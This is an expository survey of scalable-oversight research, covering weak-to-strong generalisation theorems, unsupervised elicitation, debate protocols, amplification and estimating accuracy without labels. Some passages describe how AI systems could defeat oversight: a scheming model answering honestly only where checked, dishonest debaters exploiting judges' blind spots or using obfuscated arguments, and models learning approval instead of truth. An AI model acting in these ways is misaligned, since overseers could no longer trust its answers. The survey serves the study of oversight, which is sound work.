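A robust student can't copy the teacher's mistakes without also getting some correctly labelled arguments wrong, which raises its training error. In practice nobody knows which labels are correct, so the theorem uses D, the share of labels that the student disagrees with. For a fully robust student, and as long as D is not too large, it gives

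true error ≤ D + α(1 − 1.5c)

With D = 20%, α = 20% and c = 0.9, the student's error is at most 13%, which is lower than the teacher's. With c = 0.5, the bound is 25%, so the student may be no better than the teacher.

A second theorem covers questions that the teacher left unlabelled. It assumes that every large enough set of the student's mistakes on these questions has neighbours among the correctly labelled questions, and that every large enough set of its right answers on them has neighbours among the mislabelled ones. For a fully robust student, the error on the unlabelled questions is then at most the larger of q and (D − cα) / (c(1 − 2α)). The table uses D = 12%, α = 10% and q = 1%.

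| Expansion c | Highest possible error on unlabelled questions |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 18% |
| 0.2 | 63% |

Both theorems extend, with a stronger form of expansion, to students that treat most neighbours alike instead of all of them.

Expansion replaces overlap. The weight ratio C depends on whether a target question also occurs in the source, which never happens here because the two sets are disjoint, while expansion depends only on whether the question has neighbours there. In place of a small λ, the student's hypothesis class must contain a rule that both fits most of the labels and treats neighbours alike. Given expansion, such a rule has a low error on both sets.

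Expansion also excludes g′, because it must hold separately within each group of questions that share a correct answer. If g′ were correct, the unlabelled questions would have the opposite answer to their labelled neighbours, and expansion would fail. Hunter Lang and colleagues proved that expansion can be estimated from a finite sample, but their estimate uses the correct answers to both the labelled and unlabelled questions. An assessor who assumes expansion for target questions therefore makes a claim about their correct answers.

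### Which mistakes a supervisor may make

The teacher's mistakes must be on questions close to ones it labels correctly. They don't have to be random, since in this theory the teacher always gives the same label to the same question. A false argument may persuade reviewers in one wording but not in others. If they reject most of its paraphrases, a student that treats paraphrases alike can learn to reject it in every wording. If the argument persuades reviewers in every wording, all its neighbours are mislabelled too, and the labels give the student no basis for rejecting it.

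The theorems also require α to be below one half for each correct answer, and this condition can fail even when most verdicts are right. The reviewers described earlier judged 70% of target questions correctly and approved a persuasive false answer on the other 30%. If half of all the answers are false, the reviewers approve 60% of the false ones, so the theorems don't apply.

Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, describe one way a strong model trained on a weak model's labels can learn to answer questions the weak model can't. They assume that some inputs contain both an easy pattern, which either model can use, and a hard pattern, which only the strong model can use. Suppose a timing bug sometimes makes a program fail a test. Reviewers who can't recognise the bug still reject the program because it failed. A strong model trained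 on their decisions may notice that the rejected programs handle memory in the same faulty way, and then reject other programs that do so even if they pass every test.

Only inputs with both patterns teach the student the hard one. If 200 of 10,000 labelled programs contain both, the student has about 200 useful examples of the bug. Shin and colleagues call the share of such inputs the *overlap density*. "Overlap" here means that two patterns occur in the same input, not that two regimes share inputs. They combine this density with expansion to bound the student's error. Suppose the weak labels are wrong on 40% of inputs that contain only the hard pattern. A robust student disagrees with 40% of the labels on those inputs, but accepts all the correct labels on inputs with both patterns. The bound on its error is then 8% if c is 0.9, but 40% if c is 0.5.

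To find the useful inputs, Shin and colleagues set aside inputs on which the weak model has low confidence, assuming that these contain only the hard pattern. They then select the confident cases that most resemble them. This step would fail if reviewers were confident in their mistakes. Training on approval may also leave fewer useful inputs, since an AI that learns to avoid failed tests but keeps the timing bug produces fewer programs with both signs. The hard pattern must also mean the same thing wherever it occurs. If it indicates a bug only in programs that also fail a test, the student will reject sound programs that contain it.

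### Misfit between student and teacher

A different line of theory concerns what the student is unable to learn. Suppose answers are numbers, error is the average squared difference from the correct answer, and the student can only learn weighted sums of certain features. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, explain that the teacher's error then splits into a part the student can represent, which it inherits in full, and a part it can't, which training filters out. If the student can represent the correct answers exactly, the parts add up as in Pythagoras's theorem:

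teacher's error = student's error + misfit

The *misfit* is the average squared difference between the student's answers and the teacher's labels. If the teacher's error is 0.25 and the misfit is 0.16, the student's error is 0.09. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) extends this result to another measure of error, and proves that under certain assumptions the student's error is lower than the teacher's by at least their disagreement. For classification, it traces the main limits to the teacher's accuracy, the teacher's calibration (how well its stated confidence matches how often it is right), and students training too long on the teacher's labels.

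Li and Cai show that misfit, which can be measured without correct answers, can be a misleading measure of improvement. In their example, each question has three features, u, z and v, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. A teacher answers 2u + z + v. The student can't use v, so it learns 2u + z.

| Correct answer | Teacher's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|
| ½u + v | 3.25 | 4.25 |
| −½u − v | 11.25 | 8.25 |

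The questions, labels, student and misfit are the same in both rows, but training on the labels hurts in one and helps in the other. The student can't represent the correct answer in either row, because that answer depends on v. The student's ability to represent the truth plays the same role as a small λ, and that ability can't be confirmed from unlabelled data.

A few correct labels can settle such cases. Li and Cai prove that for a choice between several supervisors, the number of labels needed depends on how many quantities the unlabelled data do not determine, not on how many features the student has. With three supervisors there are at most two such quantities. But the correct labels must come from the questions the student will be used on.

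A richer student can represent more truths but also more of its teacher's mistakes, and then the misfit and the improvement disappear. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, ordinary training on weak labels should produce a perfect imitator with a PGR of 0. They also expect future models to be very good at predicting what people think, whereas the large models they tested had no particular reason to learn how a small model goes wrong. Their experiments may therefore make imitation look easier to avoid than it will be in oversight.

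### Methods that go beyond the labels

Burns and colleagues add a *confidence loss*, a training term that makes the student more confident in its own answers even when they contradict the labels. This helps if the student's confident disagreements are usually correct. They also try *bootstrapping*, where each model trains a slightly stronger one, which assumes that mistakes shrink from step to step. Jeon and colleagues use several weak supervisors and let the student learn how much weight to give each, starting with questions on which all of them agree, which is unsafe if the supervisors share a mistake.

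*Label refinement* uses the strong model's own knowledge to improve the labels before training. Developers show the model some questions with weak labels as examples and ask it to relabel each question. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) analyses this method. It assumes that a model answers using one of several hidden concepts, and that the ideal system differs from the original only in how often it uses each concept. The examples help the model infer which concept the developers want.

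That inference is rarely certain. Suppose the concepts are "correct" and "what people would approve", and they give different answers to 30% of questions. If the model follows the correct concept 90% of the time, about 3% of the refined labels are wrong, and relabelling more questions doesn't reduce that share. Somerstep and colleagues prove that both refinement and direct training on weak labels generally leave an error of this kind. An idealised statistical procedure would remove the error in their model, but they think the procedure may be impractical for real tasks such as mathematical reasoning. Reviewers who share mistakes make the problem worse, because examples containing those mistakes are evidence for the wrong concept.

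### Unsupervised elicitation

If flawed labels point towards the wrong concept, developers can try to do without labels. *Contrast-consistent search*, which Collin Burns and three colleagues introduced in 2022, looks for truth inside the model. Clymer and colleagues describe the method as using the negation property of probability, which is that the probabilities of a statement and its negation sum to 1.

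1. Turn each question into a pair of statements, one with the answer "yes" and one with "no".
2. Record the model's internal activations for both, and remove the average difference between "yes" and "no" statements.
3. Train a simple classifier that turns activations into probabilities p(yes) and p(no), by minimising the average of (p(yes) + p(no) − 1)² + min(p(yes), p(no))².

The first term penalises incoherent answers and the second penalises indecision. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 have a penalty of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 have a penalty of 0.25. But any rule that marks exactly one statement in each pair as true has a penalty of 0. Marking the statement that people would approve is such a rule if people always approve exactly one of the two. Marking the false statement as true is another, so someone has to supply outside information to tell true from false.

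*Internal coherence maximisation* searches for a set of labels instead. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, give each set a score:

score = a · (sum of the log probabilities of each label, given all the others) − (number of contradictions)

The model supplies the probabilities, and the developers choose the weight *a*. One example of a contradiction is two different answers to the same sum, both labelled "true".

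1. Give a few questions, typically eight, random labels.
2. Pick another question, or return to an earlier one, and give it the label the model finds most likely in light of the others.
3. Repair any contradictions this causes.
4. Keep the change if the score rises. If it falls, keep it only with some probability, which shrinks for larger falls and as the search goes on.
5. After many rounds, train the model on the resulting labels.

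The score rewards predictable labels and penalises contradictions. With 50 sums, two rival answers to each, and a set to 1, labels that track correctness score about −10.5 if each is predictable with probability 0.9. Labelling everything "true" makes each label easier to predict, say with probability 0.99, but it also produces 50 contradictions, which bring the score down to about −51.

| Element | Assumption |
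|---|---|
| Source | No labelled questions, only the text from which the model first learned |
| Target | The unlabelled questions themselves |
| Overlap | The model's concept of correctness still applies to these questions |
| Labels | None, but logical relations between answers constrain them |
| Extra structure | Truth is the most salient feature that satisfies those relations |

A feature is *salient* if the model represents it prominently enough for such a search to find it. Wen and colleagues built a task without a salient answer, in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. Their method did no better than guessing on this task.

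What people would approve may be more salient to the model than what is true. Suppose the model predicts each correct answer with probability 0.90 and each answer people would approve with probability 0.92, and neither set contains contradictions. If the score is the sum of the natural log probabilities, the approved answers score about 22 points higher over 1,000 questions, and the gap grows with the number of questions. Removing the human labels therefore doesn't remove human error if the model learned about people's opinions from their writing.

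### When pretraining already contains the right concept

All these schemes work best if the model already has the concept people want. During *pretraining*, the initial training on huge amounts of text, it may have learned what makes an argument valid or a program correct. Burns and colleagues reason that a model able to write complicated code should also know whether the code does what the user asked. If so, supervision only has to select the right concept, which takes much less information than teaching it.

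Suppose pretraining leaves a million candidate concepts, and correctness is one of them. By a standard calculation, about 1,700 correct labels give 95% confidence that every candidate that matches them all has a source error below 1%. A trillion candidates would require only about 3,100. This is a good reason to think that a modest set of trustworthy labels can exclude nearly all the alternatives. But if "what people would approve" is among the candidates, it can match all the labels too.

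The best case excludes this g′ only if the model has a concept of correctness that is separate from human opinion and extends to the target questions. Burns and colleagues warn that their own tests may overstate how easy it is to elicit such knowledge, because pretraining text contains human answers to similar questions. Knowledge that no one has written down may be harder to elicit.

Training must also favour correctness over approval. Labels can help on questions that people usually get wrong but whose right answer is known, such as those about common misconceptions. These labels rule out a model that gives the answer most people believe, but not one that gives the answer the best-informed expert would reach. To rule out the latter, the scheme relies on salience or some other preference built into training. That preference may favour an unintended concept. For example, Clymer and colleagues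 found that reward models favoured answers that resembled internet text over answers that followed instructions.

Finally, these schemes assume that the system does not choose its answers strategically. The theories above describe learners whose behaviour follows from data and training. A *scheming* model, one that covertly pursues its own aims, could give correct answers wherever people can check them and misleading answers elsewhere. Radhakrishnan sees no clear way yet to become confident that weak-to-strong methods would work on such a model. Good results in subjects that people can evaluate would not be enough evidence, because the model could probably tell those subjects from the ones where its answers matter most.

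## What schemes that break a question into checkable parts assume

Other schemes are designed to avoid the transfer altogether. Their designers break each question that nobody can check into smaller ones that people can check, so they don't have to rely on a system to generalise. For example, an engineer may be able to say whether one step in a four-hundred-page safety argument follows from the two before it, even though nobody can say whether the whole argument is right. If people judge every part correctly and their answers settle the original question, a target question becomes a set of source questions.

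### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training two AI systems against each other.

1. Both debaters see a question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements.
3. A person reads the exchange and decides which debater said the most true and useful things.
4. Training rewards the winner and penalises the loser by the same amount.

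Two debaters asked where a traveller should go on holiday might answer Alaska and Bali. The debater for Alaska objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the other replies that an express service takes two weeks. The judge only has to settle the last point, rather than compare everything about the two places. The hope is that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and that debaters who want to win will therefore learn to be honest.

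Irving and colleagues supported this with a result from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. They replaced the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Such a program can answer questions in the class P on its own, and questions in the class NP if it only has to check a solution that somebody else found. If it judges debates of polynomial length, the right answer wins for every problem in PSPACE, provided both debaters play perfectly. PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if the computation takes exponentially long.

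For example, suppose a debater claims that 173 of the numbers below 1,024 are prime, when the true count is 172. It must also say how many primes lie in each half of the range. If the two counts add up to 173, at least one is wrong, and the opponent points to it. They then halve that range and repeat the process. After ten halvings only one number is left, such as 1,001, which the first debater has to call prime. The judge divides it by 7 and rules against that debater. For the roughly 10^30 numbers below 2^100, the debate needs only 100 halvings and one test of whether a number is prime.

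| Element | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Source | Narrow claims that the judge can settle |
| Target | The original questions |
| Overlap | Every debate about a target question can end on a narrow claim of this kind |
| Labels | The judge is right about the final claim, even when a debater has steered towards it in order to win |
| Extra structure | An honest debater can find the flaw in any false argument, and training leads to honest play |

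People are less reliable than a program that tests for primes. Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already thinks. They also ask whether people can check inferences that contain words they don't understand. A judge who knows no category theory may still see that a certain "free functor" must be unique, given "left adjoints are unique" and two similar premises, but a debater might hide a flaw in such a passage. A judge might also be able to follow any three consecutive statements in a debate of a hundred statements, but not the whole debate.

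A small test in "AI safety via debate" suggests that debaters will look for a judge's weak points. The judge was a classifier that saw only six pixels from an image of a handwritten digit. Debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%, but the successful lies were concentrated on a few confusions, such as calling a 5 an 8. The judge's errors were more scattered when the pixels were chosen at random.

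Debate also assumes that training will lead to honest play. Two debaters that learn to be honest might forget how to expose lies because they no longer encounter any, and one could then win by lying again. Irving and colleagues note that self-play has worked well in games such as Go, but they know of no theoretical guarantee that it will reach the best strategy.

### Obfuscated arguments

The PSPACE result gives the debaters unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, but the debaters must write out the complete argument in a form people can judge. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, that written argument can be far too long for an AI to produce even when the AI's own computation is short. Designers therefore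 want debaters to explore only one path through the argument, which again raises the question of whether an honest debater can find the right path.

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, tested this with human debaters and judges, mostly on physics problems. They fixed several problems by changing the rules. For example, a dishonest debater could make an ambiguous statement and choose its meaning later. They prevented this by letting the opponent question a copy of the debater saved when it made the statement, so the copy did not know how the debate had continued. But they found no remedy for *obfuscated arguments*, in which both debaters know the conclusion is wrong but neither can locate the mistake.

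Take a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A dishonest debater argues that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X, so it must be prime. The honest debater can run a standard test that shows the number isn't prime, but it can't say which half of the argument is wrong without finding a factor, which may take far more computation than it has. It can only reply that one of the two claims must be false. The dishonest debater can say the same about the honest proof, so the judge sees each debater claim that the other's argument contains a mistake, without saying where.

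Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would defeat a real judge, because the two arguments look so different. The arguments in their physics debates were harder to tell apart. At each step of such an argument, a debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if that answer is wrong, then argues that the subclaim supports the answer. After ten steps, a debater with a wrong answer has probably assumed something false, but nobody knows at which step. Honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step, since an expert who reached an answer by experience has to replace that experience with explicit reasoning.

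They concluded that people can trust an argument only if a random search would expose its flaws. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one wrong step is enough to ruin it. A judge who checks 50 steps at random has a 5% chance of finding the wrong one. If instead the conclusion fails only when at least 200 steps are wrong, a judge who checks 20 steps of a failed argument at random has about a 99% chance of finding a wrong one.

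### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate so that the honest side can win without finding the flaw.

1. A *prover* answers the question, and an *estimator* states how probable it thinks each answer is.
2. The prover breaks its claim into subclaims, and the estimator gives probabilities for them.
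3. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low.
4. They break that subclaim down in the same way, and continue until they reach something a person can judge.

In each round, the prover gains points if it correctly predicts whether the estimator's previous probability is higher or lower than its new ones. In the last round, the previous probability is compared with the human verdict instead. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

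Suppose exactly one of ten subclaims is false and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true, but gives no chance that all ten are true. If the prover picks one and says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 points nine times in ten and loses 0.9 points one time in ten, so it averages zero. The obfuscated argument fails even though nobody has found the false subclaim.

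Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that for every prover there is an estimator, with not much more computing power, that keeps the prover's gains from false answers close to zero. How much more depends on the number of subclaims per step, q, because their bound on the estimator's size contains the factor 2^(3q), which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof constructs the estimator by a procedure that needs the correct answers, so nobody can run it on target questions, and a good estimator still has to be found through training.

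An estimator can also undermine a correct argument by assigning slightly low probabilities to many true subclaims. An honest prover can therefore be sure of winning only if its argument is *stable*. A step is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being changed from its correct value, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ · ε, however the changes are correlated.

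Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. To overturn the claim that most studies find it works, a quarter of the favourable studies have to be wrong. If a random quarter of them is always wrong, each has a 25% chance of being changed and the conclusion changes every time, so ρ is 4. For a conclusion that needs all 100 of its subclaims to be true, ρ is 100. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ^d, where d is the number of levels in the argument. With five levels, that is about 1,000 debates for a ρ of 4 and 100,000 for a ρ of 10, ignoring constants.

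Without a stable argument, the protocol rejects true claims but still gives the prover no reason to make false ones. This is safer than accepting false claims, but the prover may be unable to find a stable argument for some correct answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using machine-checked proofs for mathematics, where a proof depends on every step, and their protocol for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

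A July 2026 revision corrects an error in the main theorem. An earlier version had defined stability by conditional probabilities instead of each subclaim's overall probability of being wrong.

Their guarantee about trained systems requires the prover to know the answer to every subclaim and to give a stable argument. Each condition may fail on at most a share ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions. If training then reaches the right kind of equilibrium, the prover answers more than 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly. For 90% accuracy with a ρ of 4 and five levels, each condition may fail on only about five questions in a million. Training may well work with more exceptions, but the theorem no longer guarantees it. The protocol also treats human judgement in the last round as the truth, so it does not protect against mistakes that people share.

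### Learning from the judge

A debater that knows exactly how the judge decides can work out the best arguments, but debaters in training have to learn from the judge's verdicts. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, treat this training as *online learning*, in which a learner answers one question at a time and gets feedback after each. A proposer gives an answer, a responder argues against it, and both see the verdict but never the correct answer. The researchers count how often the proposer's answer is wrong.

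Rewarding the responder simply for winning can fail. Every responder loses to a proposer with an irrefutable argument, so a responder that never objects is as good as any other when judged by its worst case. In one example, a responder that never objects lets the proposer be wrong in at least a quarter of all rounds on average. Judging the responder only on the rounds it could have won keeps the expected number of mistakes to at most 1.5.

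Even with this better objective, adversarial debaters can fail where cooperative ones succeed. In a second example, one special question has an unknown answer, but the judge reveals it whatever the debaters say. Two cooperating debaters therefore make at most one mistake. An adversarial proposer could lose half of all rounds if other questions came up, because it has to guess which argument will convince the judge each time. It can therefore guess at random on the special question too without making its worst case any worse. If that question comes up in every round, the proposer is wrong half the time. The objective allows this failure but doesn't make it inevitable, since a proposer that reused the judge's first verdict would avoid it.

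The result about misjudged debates matters more for oversight. Let d now be the fewest mistakes that cooperating debaters can guarantee when the judge is always right. Lechner and colleagues proved that for every d there are problems where k misjudged rounds force on the order of d · k mistakes. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees a label for each question, k wrong labels add only about k mistakes, plus lower-order terms.

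If d = 10 and the judge is wrong in k = 20 of 1,000 rounds (2%), then d · k = 200. Ignoring constants, the learner could therefore be wrong in 200 rounds (20%), compared with roughly 2% in ordinary online learning.

Their construction explains the difference. The debaters face the same yes-or-no question in every round, with 4d possible arguments. Exactly one argument is decisive if the answer is yes, and none is if the answer is no. Each misjudged round can hide the decisive argument once. With the numbers above, there are 40 arguments, and the debaters must try each one 21 times to be sure. At two arguments per round, this takes 420 rounds, during which they don't know the answer and can expect to make at least about 100 mistakes.

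This is a worst case, and real judges may not fail on exactly the argument that matters. But debaters choose arguments to win, so a judge's mistakes may well be concentrated where they do damage.

### Amplification and recursive reward modelling

Debate is a search for a single path through an argument. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes *iterated amplification*, which instead trains an AI to imitate a person helped by copies of that same AI.

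1. A person receives a question and asks the current AI a few subquestions.
2. The person combines the subanswers into an answer.
3. A second model learns from these records how the person chooses subquestions and combines answers, so that it can process many more questions in the same way.
4. The AI trains on the resulting questions and answers, and the process starts again.

At first the AI can't help, and it learns to answer only the questions that the person can answer alone. It can then answer those questions when they come up as parts of slightly harder ones. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) describes the same process as a series of systems, each of which answers subquestions to help train a more powerful successor. If every question has five subquestions, an answer after ten rounds can rest on a tree with nearly ten million questions at the bottom.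 Nobody writes out or reads the whole tree. The person sees one question at a time, with the answers to its immediate subquestions, and never learns how the AI arrived at those answers.

*Recursive reward modelling* uses assistance to judge work rather than to answer questions. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) sets out reward modelling as a research direction. Ordinary reward modelling trains an agent on the scores of a reward model. In the recursive version, agents trained this way help the user evaluate the next agent. To judge a long safety report, for instance, the user might first train one agent to check calculations and another to find missing evidence. The tree now consists of evaluation tasks, each of which must be easier to evaluate than the one it supports.

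| Element | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Source | Questions that a person can answer or evaluate, given correct help with a few parts |
| Target | The questions at the top of the tree |
| Overlap | Training covers every kind of subquestion that comes up |
| Labels | People choose good subquestions and combine the answers correctly at every level |
| Extra structure | Every hard question breaks down into such parts, and the AI learns each level without adding many mistakes |

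Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five computing tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. A system trained this way learned them almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. However, a fixed program rather than a person broke up the questions, and they say the tests don't show whether people can break up real tasks. They also leave it to the designer to choose training questions that cover all the subquestions. If a safety assessment leads to a subquestion about a new concept, the AI has to generalise to it, so the transfer problem recurs with the subquestions.

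Debate requires less of people than amplification does, because an AI opponent looks for the weak point. Amplification needs about ten levels to find the best of 1,000 holiday destinations by comparing pairs, while a debate needs two statements, since the opponent can name a better place. Irving and colleagues suggest giving amplification the same advantage by training an AI to choose the subquestions that best expose inconsistent answers.

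Errors compound quickly when every part has to be right. If people misjudge each of 100 steps with a probability of 1%, independently, the chance that they get them all right is

0.99^100 ≈ 37%

For a 95% chance that the whole chain is correct, reviewers need an error rate of about 0.05% per step. A majority vote among three independent reviewers would reduce a 1% error rate to 0.03% and raise the chance for the whole chain to 97%. But voting doesn't help with mistakes that all three reviewers share.

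Stability helps even when mistakes are correlated. If an argument is 4-stable and people misjudge each part 1% of the time, the conclusion is wrong at most 4% of the time, whatever the correlation. If an argument has 100 steps that must all be right, ρ is 100 and the bound is 100%, which is useless. An assessor should therefore ask for the error rate on single parts and for the number of parts that could be wrong without changing the answer.

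### Experts who can only rule answers out

Some questions don't break into steps and draw on more fields than any one expert knows. For these, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, divide the K possible answers among experts, one answer each. For each question, they ask one expert, chosen at random, whether the answer in that expert's field is the right one. A heart specialist, for example, may be able to say that a patient's illness is not a heart disease without knowing what it is.

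These rejections are enough to estimate an AI's accuracy, A. When the AI is wrong, it has picked one of K − 1 wrong answers, so a randomly chosen wrong answer matches it with a probability of 1/(K − 1). If the AI avoids the rejected answer in a share q of cases, then

A = (K − 1) · q − (K − 2)

With four possible answers, an AI that avoids the rejected one 95% of the time is right 85% of the time. Rejections carry less information than full answers, so the team needs 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many rejections for the same precision, where K is the number of possible answers and A is the AI's accuracy. That is 3.5 times as many for an AI that is right 80% of the time with four possible answers, and 71 times as many for one that is right 20% of the time with sixteen.

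The formula also magnifies mistakes. With sixteen options, an error of one percentage point in q becomes fifteen points in A. The most dangerous mistakes are those that experts share with the AI. Suppose the AI is right 70% of the time on questions with four options, and each of its wrong answers also fools the expert for that answer. No expert then rejects the AI's answer, so the formula puts its accuracy at 100%. An estimate based on the answers that experts confirmed would be about 77%, because when the AI is wrong, the expert for the right answer would still confirm it. A large gap between the two estimates is therefore a warning sign.

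In the tests by Yin and colleagues, a program generated the experts' verdicts from known answers. The tests support the statistics but don't show how reliably real specialists recognise when a hard question is outside their field. The method also requires the right answer to be on the list. If two software components cause a fault only in combination, each component's engineers may truthfully say that theirs works.

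### Accepting a claim after enough checks

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, consider a person deciding whether to accept one particular claim. In their example, an AI claims that a conference timetable has no conflicts. The organiser lists all J requirements before asking the AI anything, then draws one at random and compares the relevant entries with the original records. If there is a conflict, this check exposes it with probability at least 1/J, whatever the AI says.

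In general, let q now be an upper limit on the probability that a false claim passes a check, and let c be the lowest probability that the person carries out the check correctly. A false claim then passes with a probability of at most

1 − c · (1 − q)

The person rejects the claim at the first failed check and accepts it once the product of these limits falls to a chosen level, δ. Zhang and colleagues proved that the probability of accepting a false claim is then at most δ, even if the AI adapts its replies. The probability of accepting a true claim is at least the product, over all the checks, of the chances that the AI replies adequately and the person checks the reply correctly.

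The table uses δ = 5% and c = 98%, and assumes that the AI's replies are always adequate.

| Chance that a false claim passes one check, at most | Checks needed | Guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | 96% |
| 50% | 5 | 90% |
| 99% | 305 | 0.2% |

The last row describes a timetable with 100 requirements, only one of which fails. Random checks are unlikely to find that failure, just as they are unlikely to find the single wrong step in an obfuscated argument, so the organiser would do better to check the whole list once.

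Some tasks have checks that catch any mistake with high probability. To verify the product of two large matrices (tables of numbers), a person can multiply both the claimed product and the original matrices by the same random column of zeros and ones and compare the results. If the claimed product is wrong anywhere, the results will differ at least half the time. Nobody knows a comparable check for safety arguments. A reviewer can ask about random steps, but a missing consideration does not appear in any step, and nobody can list in advance every requirement a safe system must meet.

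| Element | Partitioned supervision | Acceptance through checks |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Whether the answer in one expert's field is right | Single checks, such as a comparison of two times |
| Target | Which answer is right | Whether the whole claim is true |
| Overlap | An expert covers every possible answer | Whatever makes the claim false can cause some check to fail |
| Labels | Experts judge correctly within their own field | People carry out each check correctly with at least a known probability |
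| Extra structure | The right answer is on the list, and chance decides which expert to ask | Someone has proved a limit on how often a false claim passes |

### Where the transfer assumption goes

All these schemes spare people from judging a target question as a whole by assuming that the parts settle the whole and that people judge the parts correctly. The second assumption is the original transfer assumption on a smaller scale, because the parts may differ from the narrow claims on which people have been shown to be reliable. For example, they may contain unfamiliar concepts, or an AI may have selected them. If people misjudge 1% of narrow claims, and a dishonest debater can steer towards any of 100 unrelated claims, there is a 63% chance that people would misjudge at least one of them. An honest opponent can steer away from some of the claims that people would misjudge, but only if it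 recognises them.

Moving the assumption to the parts is still an advantage, because people can investigate them. A team can draw a random sample of the final claims from debates about real target questions and have experts study each claim for days. This gives an error rate for parts of the target questions themselves, which nobody can obtain for whole answers. It doesn't establish whether the parts left something out, or whether the honest debater missed a flaw in a branch of the argument that the debate never reached. A designer has to defend assumptions on both points separately, for example by showing that the argument would still hold if it contained several undiscovered mistakes.

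What the scheme assumes also depends on when it is used. Irving and colleagues note that after training, the debaters can state their answers without debating, and that because people lack the time to judge every debate, a model can learn to predict their verdicts. Both shortcuts save a great deal of work, but each again relies on transfer from cases that were checked to cases that were not. The first assumes that a system that was honest under debate will stay honest without it, and the second assumes that a model of the judge will be right about debates no person has read. To avoid both assumptions, a developer has to run the debate on the answer in question and have a person judge it.

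## Which assumptions can be tested without answers from the target regime

Every scheme described so far assumes something about questions whose answers nobody can check. An assessor can test these assumptions only with labelled source questions, unlabelled target questions and the AI's answers to both. With these, the assessor can refute many of the assumptions but confirm very few.

### Estimating accuracy without answers

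Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that measuring how often an AI is right on target questions is, in general, as hard as finding the right answers. An assessor who knows everything about the source regime, including its right answers, and knows exactly how likely each target question is can work out the target accuracy of any rule they are given if and only if their assumptions leave just one possibility for the right answers in the target regime.

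If only one labelling is possible, overseers can count the rule's mistakes against it. If two labellings, g and g′, are both possible, a rule that follows g′ wherever they differ is wrong on all of those questions if g is correct and right on all of them if g′ is correct. If g and g′ differ on 20% of target questions, the rule's accuracy is 20 percentage points lower under g than under g′, so any single estimate of it is at least 10 points off in one of the two cases. An AI that has learned to say what people would approve of is a rule of this kind.

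Garg and colleagues give an example in which the same data fit two kinds of shift. To put numbers on it, suppose a tool gives each argument a suspicion score. In the source regime, half the arguments are sound and half are flawed. The sound ones have scores in a bell curve centred on 0 and the flawed ones in a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The target scores look like a mixture of 90% of the first curve and 10% of the second. There are two simple explanations:

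- Under *label shift*, sound and flawed arguments still have the same scores as before, but only 10% of arguments are now flawed.
- Under covariate shift (a shared labelling function), an argument with a given score is as likely to be flawed as before. A score of 1, for example, still means a 50% chance.

| Judge | Target error under label shift | Target error under covariate shift |
|---|---|---|
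| Approves every argument | 10% | 28% |
| Rejects scores above 1 | 16% | 16% |

The data don't even determine which judge is better. Garg and colleagues state that the two assumptions give different error rates for every rule. The second judge is an exception, since its error rates are the same under both. But the first judge's rates differ, so no estimation method is right under both assumptions.

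Practical methods therefore add an assumption, often without stating it. Garg and colleagues propose a method that relies on the AI's confidence. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of source answers above it equals the share that are correct. If 90% of source answers are correct, for example, 90% lie above the threshold. The method then estimates target accuracy as the share of target answers above the same threshold. On image and text benchmarks, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

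Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Error with Confidence Optimal Transport*, explicitly assume covariate shift and the same proportion of each label in both regimes. On corrupted versions of a standard set of small images, their estimates were off by 1.8 percentage points on average, compared with 4.6 for the threshold method. But the assumption of equal label proportions fails if an AI is right less often on target questions than on source questions. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, also consider how evenly a model spreads its predictions across the possible labels, which improves estimates for images but may work less well when some labels are much more common than others.

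A fall in the AI's confidence on target questions is a useful warning. Steady confidence is much weaker evidence that its answers are reliable, because an AI that imitates reviewers may be as confident about persuasive false arguments as about true ones.

### A learner that can refuse

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, allow the learner to reject a target. The learner receives labelled source data and unlabelled target data, then either rejects or accepts and supplies a rule h. For small numbers ε and δ, it must meet two conditions:

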